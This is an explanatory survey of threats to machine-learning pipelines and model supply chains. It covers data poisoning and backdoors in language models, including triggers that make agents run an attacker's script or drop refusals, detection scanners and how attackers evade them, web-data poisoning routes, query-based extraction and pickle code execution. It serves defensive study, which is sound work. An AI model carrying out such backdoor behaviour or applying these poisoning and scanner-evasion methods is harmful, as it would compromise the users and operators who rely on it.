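# Security of machine-learning pipelines and model supply chains: what practitioners know about the threats

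## How machine-learning systems are built and where they can be attacked

In machine learning, a computer performs a task using a model fitted to examples instead of written-out rules. A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs match the examples well enough. The machine-learning pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting the examples, through training and testing, to running the model in a product. Practitioners are the data scientists, data engineers and machine-learning engineers who build or run models at work.

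Most practitioners use datasets, software packages and pretrained models (models that someone else has trained) from other people, usually obtained over the internet. These components and the services that distribute them form the model supply chain. Machine learning inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says that machine learning also depends on collected data and on models and plugins that third parties develop.

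### One small team's pipeline

A three-person team at an online retailer might want a model that labels each customer message as routine, urgent or fraudulent and drafts a reply. They can't afford to train a language model from scratch, so they download a pretrained one from a model hub, a public site where people share models. The largest hub is Hugging Face. The team then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on their own data: old messages from the company's inbox, plus complaints and reviews scraped from public web pages. Finally, they put it behind a chat window that any customer can use.

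The scraped text comes from sites where anyone may post, so a stranger can write messages in the hope that the team will collect them. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If the team hires contractors to label the messages as routine, urgent or fraudulent, the contractors can tamper with the labels. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language-model system into 32 stages according to who has access to what. It classes a compromised annotator as an insider, who can corrupt the training signal at its source. All these attackers would be trying to influence the finished model. A fraudster, for example, would want it to classify refund scams as routine.

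The training code is a short program that the team writes on top of many packages by other people, which depend on further packages. A package's maintainer can turn malicious, or an outsider can take over the maintainer's account. An attacker can also publish a package whose name is one typo away from a popular one, which is called typosquatting. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance issued jointly by agencies from eight countries, lists typosquatting among the current risks.

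A malicious package usually runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, so it can read any customer messages, cloud passwords and keys to other machines that person has access to. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a real case in which a compromised dependency of the training library PyTorch let attackers steal SSH keys, the files that engineers use to log in to remote computers. NIST notes that someone who controls the source code of the learning algorithm, or of a library it uses, can also plant hidden behavior in the resulting model.

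The pretrained model is harder to inspect than anything else the team takes from outside. Besides the weights, the download usually contains configuration files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces that the model can process, and it may contain a loading script. The team may also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for some task. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a malicious adapter can change the model's behavior without changing the base weights, and how a tokenizer can alter the way dangerous strings are split. *Conjunctive Poisoning* describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, pairs it with altered wrapper code and metadata, and uploads them together. The output changes when hidden conditions in the wrapper are met, but a team that compared the weights with the original would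 find no difference.

A model's original uploader, anyone who re-uploads a popular model, or an intruder at the hub can supply a malicious model for a team to download. Batzolis and colleagues add that an attacker can do the same by claiming the name of a model that its owner has retired. The download can let the attacker control the model's answers or run a program on the team's machine.

After fine-tuning, the model goes into cloud storage, next to the training data, the test results and the scripts that push new versions to the website. The storage service is almost the only outside component at this step. But anyone with a stolen password or key can copy the model or swap it for another, and many models are transferred without an integrity check that would reveal the swap. Batzolis and colleagues describe a severe case in which an intruder takes over the automation that moves models into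 production, introduces a poisoned model and edits the records so that it appears to have passed its tests. The intruder then disables the model's output filters and suppresses security alerts. SSH keys like those in the PyTorch case can give an intruder this level of access.

Serving means running the model so that customers can send it messages and get answers. At this stage, the possible attacker is a customer with a valid account, who can word a message so that the model processes it incorrectly, send thousands of questions to copy the model, or extract private text from its training data. If the team later retrains on customer conversations, whatever a hostile customer typed becomes training data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened to a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter, which trained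 on what other users wrote to it and was posting harmful tweets within 24 hours.

### Attacks on what the model does

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that work through a model's data, inputs or outputs, and of defenses against them. Its vocabulary is not entirely settled, but a few terms are widely used.

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker can insert examples, alter existing ones or flip their labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker has no control over the labels and must use examples that look correct to anyone who checks them. An attacker may want to make the model worse for everyone or only make it get a few particular inputs wrong. NIST uses the term "model poisoning" when the attacker changes the weights directly, as the uploader of a pretrained model can. Experiments are needed to determine how much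 bad data an attack requires, though NIST says that a relatively small portion of the dataset can be enough.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method. The attacker picks a random subset of clean training examples, inserts the trigger into each, changes their labels to the one the attacker wants, and trains the model on these along with the remaining clean examples. The share of the data that is altered is called the poisoning rate.

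An outsider without access to the team's labels would need more time. Suppose the attacker posts many harmless complaints that all contain the same unusual phrase. The contractors correctly mark them as routine, and the model may come to treat the phrase as a sign of a routine message. Months later, the attacker puts the phrase into a fraudulent refund request. NIST points out that backdoor attacks require influence over both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use, but a public chat window lets the attacker supply those inputs. A pretrained model can also already contain a backdoor. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove it, since NIST cites research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning.

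An evasion attack alters an input so that the deployed model gets it wrong, without interfering with training. An attacker can change an image too slightly for a person to notice, or use a physical object. NIST mentions stickers on road signs and a printed pair of eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. Against the team's model, an attacker would reword a scam until the model let it through.

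Model extraction copies all or part of a model by querying it. Other attacks use queries to reveal information about the training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, and training-data extraction recovers the content itself, which for this team would be customers' private messages. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text contains instructions that override those of the model's owner. NIST attributes this weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

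How easy these attacks are depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's internals, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send queries. The three-person team's model falls between the two, because anyone who guesses which public model the team started from already knows its architecture and original weights. A threat model, which states who might attack, what access they have and what they want, should record this kind of partial knowledge.

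Attacks can also affect one another. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and an attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use it to craft deceptive inputs. However, one study the paper cites found that a backdoor made a model harder to extract.

### Attacks on the machine

An attacker with no interest in the model's predictions may use a package or model file just to run a program on the victim's machine with the victim's permissions, which security engineers call arbitrary code execution. This risk is obvious for a package, which is code, but less so for a model file, which looks like data. Saving a model to a file so that it can be loaded again is called serialization, and some serialization formats, notably Python's pickle, can hold instructions that run on loading. NCSC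 New Zealand also describes malicious code in scripts that run after installation, and pieces of malware hidden among a model's weights or metadata, which antivirus software may not scan.

Attackers gain data, passwords and computing power, as they would from any break-in. The guidance mentions a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised AI library also installed software that mined cryptocurrency for someone else, regardless of what their models were for.

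Attacks on the machine require different defenses from attacks on the model's behavior. A file format that holds only weights closes off one way of running hostile code but does not prevent a backdoor in those weights. Even careful vetting of the training data does not protect against a malicious package. The wrapper attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning* has features of both kinds of attack, because it uses code to change the model's answers without needing to touch the rest of the machine.

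Researchers often study only attacks specific to machine learning. NIST leaves attacks that resemble traditional break-ins to older cybersecurity taxonomies. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners about defenses and also excluded attacks that are not unique to machine learning. A study with that scope can show that a team has no protection against poisoning without showing whether the team checks its downloads. Practitioners do not always distinguish between the two kinds of threat. Kakkad and colleagues quote an earlier interview study in which participants mixed them together.

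### The limits of an accuracy test

Before release, the team will probably set aside some labeled messages, say 1,000, and count how many the model gets right. If it gets 940 right but none of the 1,000 messages contains the trigger, the team cannot tell from the 94 percent score whether the model has a backdoor.

Researchers report two numbers for a backdoor attack. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) defines clean data accuracy as the fraction of unmodified test samples that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate as the fraction of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's target class. A well-made backdoor barely changes clean data accuracy and brings the attack success rate close to 100 percent. The paper computes both numbers for the backdoored model and for a clean counterpart, using the same triggered inputs, because a clean model may also assign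 some of those inputs to the target class by mistake. A team that receives the backdoored model can compute only clean data accuracy, because it does not know the trigger and has no clean counterpart.

Inspecting a model more closely may not reveal a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can backdoor any model using a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a secret key mark a message as genuine. The backdoor responds to inputs that carry a valid signature. Nobody can feasibly produce one without the key, so ordinary queries will not find the backdoor. For certain methods that learn over random features, the paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and training data. Both results depend on cryptographic assumptions,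 and the second does not apply to the team's language model. *Backdoor Channels* aims to extend the idea to modern neural networks.

A team has to load a model to test it, and any hostile code in the model file may run as it loads. NCSC New Zealand warns that the model can still perform as expected.

### Who the practitioners are

Practitioners hold a wide range of jobs. The 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had between one and 14 years of experience. They included data scientists, data engineers, a web-scraping engineer and a software engineering intern. One predicted real-estate values, another summarized clients' contracts, and a third worked on classified data for a defense intelligence agency. Many of them worked with sensitive data, and none of these jobs required a security background.

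Training is part of the explanation. Gerosa, Wheeler and Hendrick surveyed 398 professionals involved in software development for *Secure Software Development Education 2024 Survey* (2024). Among those in data science roles, 73 percent named lack of security awareness and training as a major challenge, compared with 50 percent of all respondents, and 36 percent were unfamiliar with secure software development, compared with 28 percent overall. The report suggests that data scientists often come from academic fields that do not teach software engineering practice. That is plausible, but data scientists in the survey were almost as likely as software developers to have taken a course in secure development (45 percent against 48 percent). Computer science departments do not reliably teach security either. The report cites a 2021 study which found that only one of 24 leading US computer science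 schools required undergraduates to learn about it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes a similar lack of education in machine-learning security, and adds that without adequate standards, a system's safety still depends largely on what its builders know.

Small teams have the most trouble covering the security work that a machine-learning pipeline needs. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for building security into every step of the pipeline, divides this work among eight roles. The data scientist needs to know secure coding, the data engineer needs to know adversarial machine learning, and a dedicated security engineer handles testing and incidents. A team of three would have to combine roles, and could easily leave the security engineer's post empty.

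### Kinds of evidence

Experiments can show that an attack works and under what conditions, but not that anyone uses it, and experimenters often assume that the attacker has generous access. Finding out how widespread a weakness is requires measurement, such as counting the risky files on a hub or tracing how people adopt, pass on and use vulnerable models, as *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) does. Such measurements show exposure, but not whether anyone was harmed.

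Incident reports show that people have attacked machine-learning systems outside the laboratory, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because victims can report only the attacks they notice. Mink and colleagues suspect that reported attacks understate the true number, partly because attacks on machine learning are hard to detect.

Surveys can estimate how common a belief or habit is among practitioners if enough of the right people answer. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that education or work in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. The evidence for this contrast is weak. For work experience, the p-value (the probability of an association at least this strong arising by chance alone) was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, on either side of the customary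 cut-off of 0.05. With so few respondents, one or two different answers might have changed which result fell below the cut-off.

Interviews are better than questionnaires at finding reasons. A data scientist who has an hour to explain a project may mention that nobody ever assigned responsibility for defending the model, which a questionnaire would miss unless its designer had thought to ask. However, interviews do not give reliable percentages, and Mink and colleagues did not try to measure how common each obstacle was.

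## Experiments on poisoned data, altered weights and deployed models

### How a model learns a trigger

Poisoned examples shape a model through the same process as clean ones. In pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, a program has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the training data. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this batch after batch until it has gone through the data.

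Suppose a few hundred training documents contain a rare phrase followed by nonsense. Training on them makes nonsense more probable after that phrase. Training on clean documents makes sensible text more probable in general, but almost none of them contain the phrase, so they do little to correct what the model does after it. The finished model writes sensibly until the phrase appears, then produces nonsense.

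Benign data helps hide the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant one by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. The benign examples limited the bad behavior to inputs containing the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, a defender could catch the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Near the minimum number of poisoned examples, success depended on the random seed, which sets the random choices in a training run. The training loss, the measure of error that engineers watch during training, did not show whether an attempt had worked.

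*LLM Forensics* (2026) traces how backdoors work inside models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It splits each model's internal activity into features. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the model, and others tracked the output language. Removing certain features suppressed the switch, but the ones that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so a defender who disables only those may leave the behavior intact.

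A backdoored model can respond to more than the exact trigger the attacker planted. In the experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), other words also set off the harmful behavior, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden. Mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also made it drop them, with success rates of up to 97 percent. Other backdoors don't respond even to strings that closely resemble the trigger.

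### A fixed number of documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

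The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

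To measure the attack's success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens (20 per parameter), so these documents made up 0.0035 percent of its training data. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which reduced the share to 0.00016 percent. The last column of the table below gives the number of documents an attacker would need if success depended on keeping the share at 0.0035 percent.

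| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough in every row of the table. A larger dataset also gives an attacker more places to plant such documents, so poisoning may become easier as models grow.

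The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* reports the same result for its own backdoor. The retailer's team from the previous section therefore could not protect its model just by collecting more customer messages.

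The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behavior, producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

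A later experiment suggests that backdoors more useful to an attacker require far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7 percent of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters in text that the agent read, it did so for 10.5 percent. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4 percent in a single training run.

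These rates favor the attacker because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command. They argue this is appropriate because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The 1.4 percent rate is still notable because the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance as a note about a software fix, worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the rates were 92.7 percent with prose and 3.2 percent with conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a supposed fact from prose, which later training does not contradict, but learns a habit of response from sample conversations, which later training can overwrite.

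### Getting poison into the training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves, but an outsider would need another way to get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of buying expired domains that datasets of image links still list. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each link to hundreds of millions of images.

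The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged who requested images from them, without serving any. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in a local copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen image in 60 percent of trials.

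Carlini and colleagues described a different method for poisoning training data from Wikipedia. Many training sets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before its turn can get malicious text into the snapshot, where it stays even after volunteers correct the live page, which they usually do within minutes.

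Some of these attacks have become harder. Six of the ten datasets in the original study adopted integrity checks, which compare a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) with the one recorded when the maintainers collected the data. A replaced image fails the check, but so does one that its owner has only resized. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version have no such hashes.

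Attackers can also poison training data without buying anything, by posting comments on ordinary web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many training sets. When they swapped poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9 percent of the comments survived the conversion to plain text. Of these, 5.5 percent got through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. At these rates, about 0.13 percent of pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) would carry a poisoned comment into the final dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages there would have to try to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

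This estimate has weak points. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so they did not measure how many comments spam protection would have stopped, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 such documents.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

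Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, and experiments disagree about how much it helps.

Clean fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor in the agent experiment. The backdoor barely worked straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format that the agent used. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the success rate for the file-path trigger reached 92.0 percent. After two more stages of clean training, it was 92.7 percent. A team that tested the pretrained model for this backdoor would have found little, and its own fine-tuning would then have made the backdoor usable. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor either, since the poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 and 58.3 percent on them after pretraining.

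Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favor one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that later training on clean data removed most of the effect. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison shifted this preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found in their experiments that larger models kept more.

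The difference in behavior may explain part of this contradiction. A preference for Boeing affects answers to ordinary questions, so training on ordinary conversations may change it, whereas a backdoor remains inactive until its trigger appears. But the models, data and measures also differed, so the two studies cannot confirm this explanation. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

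Removing parts of the model is no more reliable. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from their backdoored models. The success rate of backdoors that suppressed refusals fell from about 21 percent to 10 percent or less, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made answers negative were harder to eliminate. When the researchers removed 90 percent of the components, these backdoors worked more often than before, even though the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

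### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that, for some models, a better test would not help a team that has failed to find a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key and sells applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves them.

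To state the result exactly, let *h* be an honestly trained classifier and *h′* a backdoored one. A test *T* examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h′*) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*),

where *n* is a security parameter, such as the length of the key, and ε(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. An alarm is then almost equally likely for both classifiers, so it tells the bank almost nothing.

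The proof's assumptions depend on how much access the tester has to the model. For the signature-based backdoor, the proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. This backdoor stays hidden from testers who can only query the model, but someone who inspects the model's internal structure might see the signature check.

The paper covers two types of simple model for tests that also read the weights and training data. One uses random Fourier features, passing the input through randomly chosen wave functions and fitting weights to the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random features. In both, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for the Fourier method assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for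 the network assumes that nobody can efficiently find a densely connected group of points hidden in a random graph. Neither assumption has been proved, though cryptographers rely on similar ones.

The paper also shows that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. It remained an open question whether backdoors hidden from someone who can read the weights could survive it too. As a possible defense, the client can supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the trainer used them, but this doesn't help a team that downloads a finished model.

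Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data cannot achieve the same secrecy. If poisoned labels teach a model a rule for deciding which inputs are triggers, the training procedure has learned that rule from a limited number of labeled examples. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will also fail. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. An easy secret rule could be planted and then recovered, but neither was possible with a cryptographically hard rule.

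Kaneko assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and inputs that don't. The retailer's team would have no such examples until someone attacked it. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write to the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. Anyone who uploads a model to a hub can do both.

### Searching for poisoned data and backdoored models

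Filtering training data is difficult when a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. If a filter removes 99 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 must plant 25,000, which is harder but may still be feasible. Graf and colleagues found that the filters for Dolma 3 let through 5.5 percent of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2 percent of pages with natural comments, which is little evidence that they detected the poison. Those filters are designed to remove low-quality pages, and a poisoned comment can appear on a high-quality page.

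Rewriting the data worked better against some kinds of poison. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the signal from gibberish poison, the kind used to get the 250-document result, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language remained. Poison with its rule written in prose, as in the agent experiment, would probably be hard to remove for the same reason.

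If poisoned data gets into training, a defender can still examine the finished model. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research toward a practical scanner for models with public weights. The scanner looks for three signals and, according to Microsoft, has a low false positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). It works partly by having the suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that memorized pieces of the poisoned data will appear.

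*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was a hard case for the scanner, which Hughes and colleagues describe as designed for a single fixed trigger phrase, but it shows that an attacker can choose a trigger the method is unlikely to find.

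Hughes and colleagues made the broadest comparison, building about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. In their most successful method, they took about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, added each one to some 150 prompts, and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the bad behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases.

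That result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a real defender could not be sure that the trigger was on the list. Longer phrases would be much harder to include. Three methods that used the model's internals to search for the trigger never found it. They found other strings that got around the model's safety training, which would have shown the defender that the model was vulnerable but not that someone had tampered with it.

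Other researchers try to read the trigger directly from the weights, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. When the attacker knew about the method and avoided changing the weights it examined, the method failed on all 16 backdoors, and avoiding those weights did not make the backdoors less effective. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that correctly identified four of five backdoored models. It labeled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so that label did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The researchers developed the scanner using these same 22 models, so it could perform worse on new ones.

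A positive result from any of these tools is a good reason to reject a model, but a negative result is a much weaker reason to trust it, especially if the attacker could have tried the same tool before uploading.

### Attacks through queries alone

An attacker can fool a deployed model using only its answers, although some practitioners believe the attacker must see inside it. A fraudster who rewords a scam only needs to see when a retailer's model changes its label from "fraudulent" to "routine". If the model also gives a confidence score, the fraudster can keep only the changes that lower the score for fraud. An attacker who gets no answers can practice on a similar model and hope that the same wording works on both.

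Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in a version of Qwen3-4B and instructed it to classify messages as safe or unsafe. When they added random tokens to harmful messages, 97 percent of the tokens flipped the label to safe. An attacker could find such a token using only the model's answers. The poisoning may have made this classifier unusually fragile, so the figure is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool a clean one.

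Extraction also works by querying the model. Suppose a simple fraud model multiplies each of three numbers (order value, account age and past refunds) by its own weight, then adds the results and a constant. An attacker who enters zero for all three learns the constant. Entering 1 for order value and zero for the others gives the constant plus the first weight. Two more queries of this kind reveal the remaining weights, so four queries are enough to copy the model exactly. A neural network is too complicated to copy this way, but an attacker can collect many of its answers and train another model to imitate them.

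Attacks vary widely in the number of queries they use. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compiled figures from earlier surveys of the research. Of 11 query-based evasion attacks, two needed fewer than 100 queries, eight needed 100 to 1,000, and one needed more than 1,000. Of 40 papers on extraction, five used fewer than 100 queries, nine used 100 to 1,000, 16 used 1,000 to 100,000, and ten used more.

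Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1 percent of respondents met the conditions for evasion with full knowledge of the model, but 34.6 percent met those for evasion through queries. Query limits tended toward the extremes, with about 37 percent allowing outsiders no queries and 15.5 percent setting no limit. Only 4.8 percent allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range in which most of the evasion attacks worked. A cap of a few dozen queries would stop most published attacks, but a public chat window that anyone can use under several accounts is closer to having no limit.

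### From the laboratory to real attackers

Experimenters assume that attackers have generous access. Of 32 papers on backdoors that Grosse and colleagues considered, 20 altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, but only 6.6 percent of the respondents to their survey said that outsiders could access the data they trained on. However, outsiders can tamper with public sources before a team collects data from them, and 48 percent of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, whose suppliers could have changed anything.

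Researchers can also train dozens of models and adjust the attack between runs. An attacker who posts poisoned comments has to guess which pages a developer will collect, how the filters work and what further training the model will get. The attacker may wait months for the model's release and, if the backdoor fails, may have no way to tell why.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison image datasets. In one dataset, a single domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. Their search covered only this method and these two datasets, so it could not have found poisoned text or an unused backdoor in a model.

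Success rates also don't show which attacks an attacker would choose. Nobody makes money from making a model produce gibberish, except perhaps a competitor or an extortionist. Running a program on a company's machine is worth much more, but an attacker can do that by putting the program in a single model file, which is faster and more certain than planting half a million documents in a training set.

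## Laboratory tests of model files, loading options and scanners

Pickle, the Python format mentioned earlier, is the best-known way to put a program in a model file.

### How a pickle file runs code

A trained model in memory is a set of linked Python objects, including layers, settings and large arrays of weights. Pickle saves them by writing a short program that rebuilds them. As Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO*, the loader runs this program one instruction at a time and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack. Most instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to the stack. An import instruction fetches a Python function or class by name, and an invocation instruction calls it with arguments from the stack. An alteration instruction changes an existing object, which may be outside the model.

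In a harmless file, the instructions might fetch the class for a layer and call it with the layer's size. An unrestricted loader accepts any name, so if the file names the function that runs operating-system commands and supplies a command, the loader runs that command.

Practitioners often load pickles without knowing it. PyTorch uses pickle by default, usually in files ending in .pt or .pth, according to its *Serialization semantics*. Scikit-learn, a library for simpler models, also uses pickle, often in files ending in .joblib.

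### What each format can store

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats of five widely used frameworks: PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Some formats store a complete model, while others store only the weights and leave the user to get the model's code elsewhere. The table below covers the main options, along with safetensors, a format from Hugging Face.

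| Format or option | What the file can hold | What the loader refuses | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object | Nothing | Nothing |
| PyTorch with weights_only=True | Weights and a few basic types, stored as pickle | Functions and classes outside a short list | The model's code, which must come from elsewhere |
| Keras with safe_mode=True | A complete model, described as text | Python code stored inside the model | Layers that depend on such code |
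| Skops | A complete scikit-learn model, described as text | Types that the user has not approved | Custom functions and some speed |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of standard operations | Operations outside a predefined set | The original Python object |
| safetensors | Weights and text metadata | Anything else | The model's code, which must come from elsewhere |

PyTorch has used weights_only=True by default since version 2.6. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) tested this setting and found that it blocked every harmful pickle model in the test set, but also 96 of 254 harmless ones. PickleBall, an experimental loader that works out a separate list of permitted functions for each library, blocked 52 of the same harmless models. Practitioners whose models won't load may turn the protection off.

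A restricted loader can also have bugs. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with weights_only=True.

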